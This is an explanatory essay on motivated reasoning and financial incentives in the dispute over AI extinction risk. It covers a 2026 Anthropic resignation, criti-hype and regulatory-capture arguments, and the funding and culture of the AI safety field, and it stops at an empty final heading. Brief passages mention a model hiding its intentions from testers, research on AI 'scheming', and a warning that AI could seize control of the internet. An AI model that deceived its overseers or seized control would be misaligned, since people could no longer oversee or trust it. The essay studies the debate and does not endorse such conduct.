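# Motivated reasoning and incentives in beliefs about AI risk

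## What motivated reasoning is and why it matters in the AI risk dispute

Motivated reasoning occurs when wanting a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence, usually without the person noticing. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s. In arguments about AI, three groups accuse one another of it: people who think catastrophe from AI is a serious possibility (the concerned camp), people who think catastrophe is very unlikely (the sceptical camp) and people who build the systems.

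An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, one of the "frontier labs" that train the most capable AI models. He had spent about three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. In a thread on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability.

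Coxon anticipated being accused of salesmanship. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit to fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said the risk from current models is low. The industry site The State of AI pointed out that most headlines omitted this caveat.

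Coxon's thread passed 150 million views. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, spoke of a "doom loop". The AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone.

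Much of the reaction concerned motive. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public within weeks, and commentators called the warnings a sales pitch, including Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people widely took Hubinger's post for either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing. Those readings assume opposite things about what was good for Anthropic, so the people who explained the post by the company's interest had not agreed on what that interest was.

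Such accusations are hard to make precise because estimates of AI risk don't all refer to the same thing. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. According to Axios, people inside a lab may also use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Anyone who says that a lab employee has inflated an estimate needs to specify which event it refers to and what the uninflated estimate would have been.

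Motive matters in the AI risk dispute because few outsiders can check the technical arguments, so they rely on testimony, and many of the best-informed witnesses work for the companies. It also matters for policy. Darren Jones, a British politician and former Treasury minister, wrote to the UN secretary-general and others that the debate ran from fears of the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype", and that governments must step in "either way", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But part of the critics' charge is that the big labs want regulation that would favour them as incumbents. If that is true, a government that acts on the labs' warnings without asking about motive could end up writing the rules the labs wanted.

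### Directional goals, accuracy goals and the need for a justification

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the social psychologist Ziva Kunda. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), she reviewed several decades of experiments and divided reasoners' motives into accuracy goals and directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the true answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. A forecaster who expects colleagues to pick apart her estimate of AI risk has an accuracy goal. An engineer who hopes a safety test will clear next month's product launch has a directional goal, but can have an accuracy goal as well.

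Kunda argues that both goals work by changing which beliefs and methods a person brings to the problem. People who want to be accurate choose the methods they think most appropriate and usually put in more effort, while people who want a certain conclusion choose the methods they think most likely to produce it. Kunda suggests that the process may begin with just a slanted question. The engineer asks "is the product safe?" and searches memory for signs that it is, because people testing any idea tend to look for cases that fit it. Each reason the engineer finds may be a good one, but the engineer doesn't notice that asking "is the product dangerous?" would have brought different reasons to mind. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this.

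People who use "motivated reasoning" as an insult often forget that the theory sets a limit on it. Kunda holds that people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they give up the conclusion if they cannot. They believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", so the arguments available to them limit how biased they can become.

That limit must be tighter for some subjects than for others. An investor who wants to believe that a company made a profit last year can look at the accounts, and will probably have to accept what is in them. Forecasts about the next decade of AI can't be checked this way. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a base rate, and able people have published serious arguments for both high and low estimates of the risk. A person who wants either answer can quickly find a respectable case for it.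 This leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning in both camps, but whether it actually occurs there needs separate evidence.

Different conclusions alone are not evidence of motivated reasoning. In the 1970s, critics of this research objected that people might reach self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions looked more plausible given what they already believed. The same objection applies to disputes about AI risk. Suppose a model hides its intentions from its testers. A researcher who has expected this for years counts it as confirmation, while a colleague who thinks of such models as text predictors suspects an artefact of the test. Neither needs to want a particular conclusion to react this way. Kunda thought the experiments as a whole had answered the critics, though she called the case for her own proposed mechanism "by no means ironclad". *Known Unknowns in Motivated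 Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews three questions that remain open.

Some research has found motivated reasoning even in expert scientists, Dan Kahan says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*. Kahan, who studies how group loyalties shape views of risk, says that wishes can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions. He adds that a person who sees motivated reasoning only in opponents may be engaging in it too.

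### Four routes from an incentive to a public claim

Suppose a lab employee says that AI may kill everyone, and the employee's company stands to gain from people hearing it. The gain and the statement could be connected in at least four ways, and only one of them, self-persuasion, is motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense. They could also be unconnected, if the employee is responding only to the evidence.

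Selection occurs when people who already hold a view choose jobs that fit it, or employers hire them because they hold it. The State of AI offers this as the plain reading of the September affair, arguing that a lab that deliberately recruits people who take extinction seriously will sometimes hire someone who acts on that concern. Employees' statements from before they were hired can help test this explanation, because selection implies they were already worried. The industry's history offers some evidence of this. As Seymour recounts in Jacobin, fears of extinction were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015. It had no product to sell then, though it did need to raise money. Under selection, the incentive doesn't change anyone's beliefs, but a large number of worried people at a company that hires worried people is still little evidence about the danger.

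In self-persuasion, a person's job changes what they sincerely believe. Coxon described something like this when he told Axios about what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pressing ahead. Employees who need a reason to keep building have one if they believe their rivals are reckless enough. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) similarly suggests that wanting to promote products or attract investment may lead developers to believe their chatbots are conscious, within the limits of what they can justify to themselves. A change of mind suggests self-persuasion if it comes after the job starts, favors what the job requires, and shows up in private conversation too. But new employees also learn things that outsiders do not know, and might change their minds for that reason. It would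 be fairer to compare them with outside evaluators who see the same unreleased models and own no shares in the company.

Strategic statement is saying what is useful without believing it. Critics allege this when they say that Anthropic and OpenAI hype the danger to raise their valuations. Evidence of it would be a gap between what people say in public and in private, or between what they say and what they do when acting requires a sacrifice. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so the charge fits him badly. If he is right that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, then strategic statement does happen in the labs, but it understates the danger rather than exaggerating it. A sincere claim can still be false, and Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the extinction scenario while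 crediting Coxon with showing what people at the two labs think.

In the last route, amplification, an institution promotes the sincere views that suit it and leaves others unheard, so no one has to be insincere. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but he asks why a senior employee would make what he calls an officially sanctioned statement. It is unclear from the public record whether Anthropic sanctioned it. The company did not answer the Associated Press about the resignation, and a spokesperson told CNBC that it had always been open about AI's risks. Better evidence would come from comparing the views employees voice in public with those of all staff in an anonymous survey, or from seeing how the company treats an employee whose sincere opinion is bad for business.

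Newspapers and social media also amplify claims. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's thread with a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and with Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's thread drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's resignation about one million. The argument had hardly changed, so to explain the response to Coxon, Lichtenberg points to a public that had since turned against data centres and to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people meet it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma.

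One remark from that week shows why the routes are hard to tell apart. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Selection would produce that pattern if the most worried people joined first and rose. Self-persuasion would produce it if years in the job deepen the belief, and strategic statement would if senior people own more shares and tailor what they say to that interest. The pattern would also appear if senior people see more of the unreleased models and those models are alarming. Without dates, private records or a comparison group, the remark supports all four explanations about equally.

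### Who might gain from which belief

Six groups come up repeatedly in the accusations. The table shows what each might gain or lose by taking the danger seriously and by thinking it is small. Having a possible interest in a belief is not evidence that the interest shaped it.

| Group | If they think the danger serious | If they think the danger slight |
|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders | Gain an air of power around the product and a say in the rules; lose an easy conscience and perhaps the freedom to build | Gain a free hand; lose the argument that a careful lab has to get there first |
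| Lab staff | Gain a sense that the work matters; lose peace of mind, and pay if they quit over it | Gain comfort in a well-paid job; lose standing among worried colleagues |
| AI safety field (people who work full-time on preventing AI catastrophe) | Gain grants, purpose and influence; lose the hope that fast progress will simply turn out well | Gain relief; lose funding and the point of a career |
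| Academic researchers | Gain attention and safety funding; lose credit with peers who find the subject unscientific | Gain an undisturbed research programme and good relations with industry; lose face if they are wrong |
| Investors | Gain from spending on defences that customers dare not skip; lose if governments step in | Gain from growth without brakes; lose the sales that fear brings |
| Public critics | Gain an audience for alarm; lose attention for present harms and a name for seeing through hype | Gain readers who are tired of hype; lose face if they are wrong |

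Every row has something on both sides, so a motive is available for whatever a member of the group says. The investors are the clearest example because a reporter asked them. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, that talk of existential danger is, if anything, good for AI companies, because it makes spending on AI compulsory rather than optional. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that some of his peers fear the opposite effect, that the White House might take a stake in Anthropic and dilute theirs. An analyst at the ratings firm S&P said that whether a company ends civilisation does not really come up in meetings.

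Government officials have stakes as well. When Michael dismissed Coxon's warning, his department was in a court dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of its models, and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. That gives him a reason to make light of what Anthropic's staff say, but he might have said the same without it.

Money may not be the source of bias at the AI labs. The computer scientist Cal Newport, a critic of the labs, argues that they could stop building the riskiest kind of autonomous agent now with almost no effect on projected revenue. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he offers what he calls a guess, that they are driven by an ideology of technological salvation in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it and its builders see themselves as its prophets. If he is right,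 employees could give up all their shares and remain just as biased.

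## The claim that warnings about AI serve the companies that issue them

Critics on the left, on the right and inside the AI industry claim that warnings of extinction help the companies that issue them, but they disagree about how. Some say the warnings advertise the product's power, some that they lead governments to write rules that burden competitors, and some that they distract the public from the harm AI already does. Each explanation depends on different facts, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

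### Warnings as advertisements

Seymour, in Jacobin, calls the September warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech defined in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel had in mind outside critics who accept a company's account of how powerful its technology is, object that so much power is frightening, and so spread the company's pitch for free. Seymour applies the term to the companies' own staff. He argues that warning of a machine that could destroy everyone implies that it also deserves a huge share of society's resources.

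Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that the warnings suggest to customers that software able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* discusses the warnings alongside the labs' record fundraising, and adds that OpenAI had let current and former employees sell up to $30 million in shares.

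Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, gives the fullest list of incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. Frightening claims attract investors, he argues, because a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. They are also an easy way to get attention. They let a company present itself as a saviour by promising that its product will be safe and its rivals' dangerous. Large companies can also use them to push for rules that burden competitors, and entrepreneurs can build businesses that help AI developers comply with those rules.

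Ng describes how such rewards might also change what a person believes. Someone gives a mild warning, gets praise for it and gives a stronger one, and then feels bound to stay consistent with what they have said. He says he has seen this happen, though he names nobody and adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

Most of these critics don't accuse anyone of lying. Seymour thinks Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not". Both describe amplification, so Seymour can agree when defenders of the labs show that employees really are afraid. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also suspects self-persuasion. He argues that the tech giants spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else, and that they now seem to believe it themselves.

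Seymour's argument does require the danger to be exaggerated, however. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers describe its regular behaviour as if it had goals, and he thinks the extinction scenario rests on mistaking that description for a real cause. This is a claim about machines, and its truth does not depend on who has a financial stake in AI. If he is wrong, and a model can pursue a goal its makers did not intend, a warning could be both true and good for sales. Leigh Phillips took roughly that position a day later in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), asking the left to stop dismissing whistleblowers and to confront the danger through unions and the state.

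### Whether warnings bring in money

No study seems to have measured whether extinction warnings raise or lower a lab's investment or sales. A researcher could show investors or corporate buyers the same product description with and without a warning, and compare what they would pay. Without a test like that, both sides can only cite what happened around the time of the warnings, when many other things could also have affected investment and sales.

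Investment continued after the warnings. Six days after Coxon's thread, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) reported from several sources that Anthropic was still likely to hold its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, within the year. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave the date as 19 November. However, AI stocks fell in the days around the warnings, as Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Jacobin's remark that the talk "hasn't hurt business" may well be right about Anthropic. But the critics' argument requires the warnings to help a company prosper, and a company can prosper in spite of them.

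Serazio's own research is some evidence against the theory that fear works as advertising for AI, at least to households. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports are entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Other commercials he mentions offer help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. The companies don't seem to emphasize danger in the advertising they pay for. A lab might still expect fear to work on investors, who see different material.

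Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in the prospectus it filed with US regulators on 26 October 2026, and reporters emphasised the length of that section. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages out of 335, against 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. But length is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's technology is. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could hurt their investors, who can sue over an omission, so lawyers have a strong incentive to include more risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose technology is not widely seen as a threat to humanity, used 50,400.

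Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told them that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. That dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The risk to sales therefore comes from a policy about how customers may use the product, and it would exist even if Anthropic had never mentioned extinction.

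The founders' letter in the same filing treats safety as a selling point. The founders write that they started Anthropic largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and Ortutay notes that the company presents the IPO as a step toward reducing those dangers. This closely resembles the saviour role on Ng's list. The prospectus as a whole describes safety to investors as both an expense and a reason to buy, and nobody has shown which matters more to them.

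### Rules that burden competitors

Regulatory capture occurs when established companies shape the regulation meant to restrain them so that it serves them instead. They usually do this through fixed costs. A licence or a safety audit may cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs a company with billions in revenue, and the start-up can't afford it. *Mollie Hemingway* (LaChance, 2026) quotes the conservative journalist as saying the aim is to "keep anybody else out for decades to come". Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues from a libertarian position that, whatever anyone's aims, fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that leave AI less transparent and in fewer hands. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that some people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture have business interests of their own.

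The best evidence for regulatory capture concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering limits on these models, the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so within days. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. The technology writer Mike Masnick accuses Anthropic of claiming to oppose a ban on open-weight models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good.

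A restriction would help Anthropic, which charges for access to its models and competes with some that are free. But a company that sincerely feared misuse would take the same position, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the position it took in its letter, since people who run their own models need chips.

Anthropic's record on state law looks less like capture. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. Anthropic did tell the governor, after legislators amended SB 1047, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above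 $500 million, so neither would have done much to shut out a small start-up. Most companies prefer weaker laws for themselves. Anthropic's preference for the weaker bill doesn't fit its image well, but it isn't evidence that the company used fear to burden its rivals.

As for favourable federal rules, the September warnings did prompt many members of Congress to call for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei wants to influence that regulation. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) describes an essay in which Amodei lists five things he says AI legislation should include.

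If Anthropic's warnings are meant to win friendly regulators, though, its stance seems so far to have brought it more trouble than favour in Washington. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its products. The company told investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) cites an Axios report that the company has no plans to change its behaviour.

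### Distraction from present harms

Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk gives them a convenient way to avoid the known harms of AI. She finds the timing suspicious. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown in the same week of September, just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

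This version assumes that attention is scarce, so people who worry about extinction will worry less about surveillance or water use. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar assumption in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report that headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms.

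Lennard could fairly answer that she is concerned with what politicians and newspapers do over months, which a survey taken just after people read a headline can't show. But the events of September don't obviously support her either. Lichtenberg said Coxon's audience was enormous because the public had already turned against data centres. If that is right, anger about present harms made people readier to listen to a warning about extinction, and the two worries may have reinforced each other.

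### Alexander's reply

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger seriously himself, called all three versions of the claim "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

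Alexander has good evidence that people outside the AI companies worry too. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who began campaigning on AI risk in 2023. (He also counts Hinton as unaffiliated, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned that year.) This evidence counts against the suspicion that people with something to sell made the danger up. Ball might reply that the academics got the fear from the industry, which he argues has set the terms of the debate. But the early voices he mentions include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, so the idea probably spread at least partly from academics to the industry.

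The argument that such a plot would be foolish is strong against anyone who thinks the companies planned one. A company that tells the public its product may kill them invites governments to ban the product or take it over, and gives its own staff a reason to leave. The argument has little force against Serazio, because he thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intended them to. Alexander's arguments don't refute Lennard's complaint, because warnings could crowd out other concerns even if they were sincere, decades old and bad for profits.

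Alexander's remaining point, about what the leaders said before they had companies, holds up well for Amodei. In a 62-page transcript dated 27 October 2013, he discusses strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Amodei had no AI company or product to promote at the time, and by Alexander's account he did not work in the tech industry. In July 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety and hoped AI organisations could cooperate instead of racing.

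That same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" This is one person's memory of an office conflict, but if it is accurate, Brockman was thinking about money and did not see how safety could help him raise it.

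Alexander overstates the similarity when he calls the early statements "the exact same warnings". In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet within six to twelve months. Nothing Alexander quotes from 2013 or 2017 is nearly as urgent. The record shows that Amodei did not invent his concern to sell shares, but not whether his position has strengthened that concern or made him louder about it.

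Altman's early statements are weaker evidence of a belief formed without any stake in it. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls that in a 2015 blog post he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But he was already an investor in start-ups, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. Only months before the founding, he said that AI would probably end the world but that "there'll be great companies" before it did, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He may have been both sincere and half joking, but he had the danger and the business opportunity in mind together from the start.

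### What the leaders said as their companies grew

Lab leaders did not keep issuing warnings steadily as they needed more money, as they presumably would have if warnings were a dependable way to raise it. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024, Amodei published an optimistic essay, partly to counter his image as a "doomer", according to *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026).

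In another essay, published in January 2026, Amodei criticised people who had discussed the danger in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur to distance himself from people more worried than he was. In September, Amodei called for slowing the development of the most advanced models. PBS News points out in *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic filed for its IPO only weeks later.

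Anthropic was raising billions of dollars from investors during the quieter period, when Amodei evidently wanted to lose his reputation for predicting doom. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings of doom reliably attract investment. The return to alarm just before the share sale fits the advertising theory better. But the models were also improving quickly in those months, which would have alarmed a sincere person too, so the timing alone can't show which explanation is right. The quieter period also fits poorly with Ng's theory of escalation, since someone trapped by his own earlier warnings would not have spent more than a year softening them.

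The early statements and the later swings are weak evidence against amplification, which can begin before a company exists. In the 2010s, some would-be founders might have expected AI to remake or destroy the world, while others expected it to become useful office software. Investors with billions to place may well have preferred the first group, for the reason on Ng's list. If so, the largest labs would be led ten years later by people who had sincerely warned of extinction all along, and one would expect to find a transcript like the one from 2013.

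To test this, someone would need to compare the founders whom investors backed with those they turned away. At least one founder, Yann LeCun, doesn't fit the pattern. He shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried. Investors will evidently fund a founder who doesn't warn of catastrophe, though LeCun was famous enough to raise money almost regardless of his views on AI's future.

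## The claim that the AI safety field depends on the danger it studies

People in the AI safety field often distrust the labs, but critics say the field has a stake in the danger too. Grants, jobs and standing in the field go mostly to people who think the danger is large. A researcher who decided it was small would have little reason to stay, and might lose an income and a circle of friends by leaving.

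Many researchers depend on the problem they study. Cancer researchers would be out of work if cancer disappeared, but nobody suspects them of imagining the disease, because there are patients whatever the researchers believe. In AI safety, the size of the problem is disputed and progress is hard to check. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studies the field, said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that it is very hard to point to specific wins or measurable signs that the field has made systems safer. If a funder's money were being wasted, the funder might not find out for years.

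The strongest version of the accusation is that worried people choose the field, funders who share the worry support them, and years among colleagues who agree make them less likely to doubt. People in such a field could sincerely reach alarming conclusions even if the danger were small.

### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen philanthropic funders. The largest, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gave about 72% of the money listed for 2025 and expects to give about 54% in 2026.

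| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | More than a dozen donors |
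| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | The investor Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| All thirteen funders | about $566M | about $1.85B | |

Manifund warns that many of these figures are best guesses and that some money appears in two rows. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so its share of AI safety funding in 2026 may be lower than 54%. The list also leaves out what the labs spend on their own safety teams.

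The field has fewer independent donors than funders because some donors give through more than one fund. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the roughly $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026. He and Tallinn are also paying for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund expected to give away about $45 million. Its fifteen evaluators include Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Alexander, who have all publicly argued that the danger is serious.

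In a post quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Its share is now falling, but partly because of the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on the success of an AI lab.

Concentrated funding makes it easier for one group's opinions to shape a field, but it doesn't show that the money has changed anyone's mind, since donors who fear a danger will naturally pay people to work on it. A better test, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to send funders equally good research proposals, some likely to reach alarming conclusions and others reassuring ones, and see which they chose.

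### What Ahmed and her colleagues found

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed and her colleagues in the journal First Monday, is the most detailed academic account of how the field sustains its beliefs. They started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. They then analysed how the community forms and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

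According to one study of the AI safety field, several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many members come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. In the study's imagined example, a student joins a campus reading group, finds the community's forums, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. Recruitment and research reinforce each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which calls the study an ethnography, draws on it to warn about intellectual monoculture and the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

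The study shows that the AI safety field has the conditions in which a group could talk itself into a belief. It examines how the community maintains itself, not whether that has happened. It also doesn't examine similar communities in depth. Economists also have their own career ladders, jargon and circles of friends, and without a comparison it is hard to know whether AI safety is unusual.

Ahmed's other remarks complicate the idea that funding changes what people believe. She told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest. She told Hendrix (2024), in the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took FTX money to get time off from teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Those professors may have added to the literature on AI risk without becoming any more worried themselves, which would be amplification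 rather than self-persuasion.

The study appeared in a special issue on power and ideology in AI, for papers that had struggled to get published elsewhere. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that the contributors peer-reviewed one another's work. So a fairly small circle of like-minded critics reviewed this study of an insular community. This is no reason to reject its findings, but anyone who thinks insularity weakens safety research should discount this study for the same reason.

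Some researchers worry that insularity already affects how AI safety researchers interpret evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a team that compares research on "scheming" by AI systems with the failed ape-language research of fifty years ago. The team suspects that concerned researchers are prone to "over-interpret in favour of ‘rogue’ AI behaviours", and notes that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers. The team takes the risk seriously, so it is hard to accuse them of wanting to dismiss it.

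### Whether people joined for the money

The field's defenders reply that its early members joined when it offered little money and even less prestige. This is largely true. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient writes in *lukeprog's quick takes* that he has thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. Coefficient and its forerunners were not making AI safety grants then.

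But most people in the field joined after 2010. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. The early members' history is good evidence of their own sincerity but weak evidence about the newcomers. Survivorship bias is also a problem, because anyone who stopped worrying during the lean years probably left.

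The defenders also say that safety researchers could earn more building AI. The argument became personal after the founders of Mechanize, a start-up whose ultimate goal is to automate all valuable work, published an essay attacking a book on extinction by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One reader of an online forum said he found it hard to read the essay in good faith, given the founders' business. Another replied that the logic "cuts both ways", writing that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that both would probably lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was very low. Yudkowsky joined the discussion and did not dispute the figure.

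Other readers thought the comparison was lopsided. By one estimate, a researcher on OpenAI's preparedness team starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in equity, while a Mechanize founder could become a billionaire. Soares used to be an engineer at Microsoft and Google and could presumably go back to industry. A sceptic replied that these are still very high salaries by nonprofit research standards, and that the argument about forgone income applies only to people an AI company would hire at that level. That seems right, since the argument fits a good machine-learning engineer much better than someone who organises student groups or writes policy briefs.

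The incentive a salary creates depends on how much of it a person would lose by changing their mind, so its size alone is a poor measure. Yudkowsky said that a donor had separately given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he told his main backer, who had been paying for rapid progress towards AI, that alignment might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that technical work on alignment would not be finished in time.

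The first of these changes went against what his backer was paying for, which is good evidence that his funding didn't simply determine his views. But both changes made him more worried, so they don't show how MIRI's donors would react if he became less worried, which is the critics' question.

One of Mechanize's founders called the claim that money had influenced Yudkowsky's views "very weak". He said he had argued against the case for AI risk for years before he could profit from doing so, and that people overestimate the influence of money and underestimate that of their social group. If he is right, comparing salaries leaves out most of the incentive. Transformer describes a field in which researchers, funders and lab employees often share offices, friends and partners, and a job at Google wouldn't make up for losing those.

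### How the field treats its sceptics

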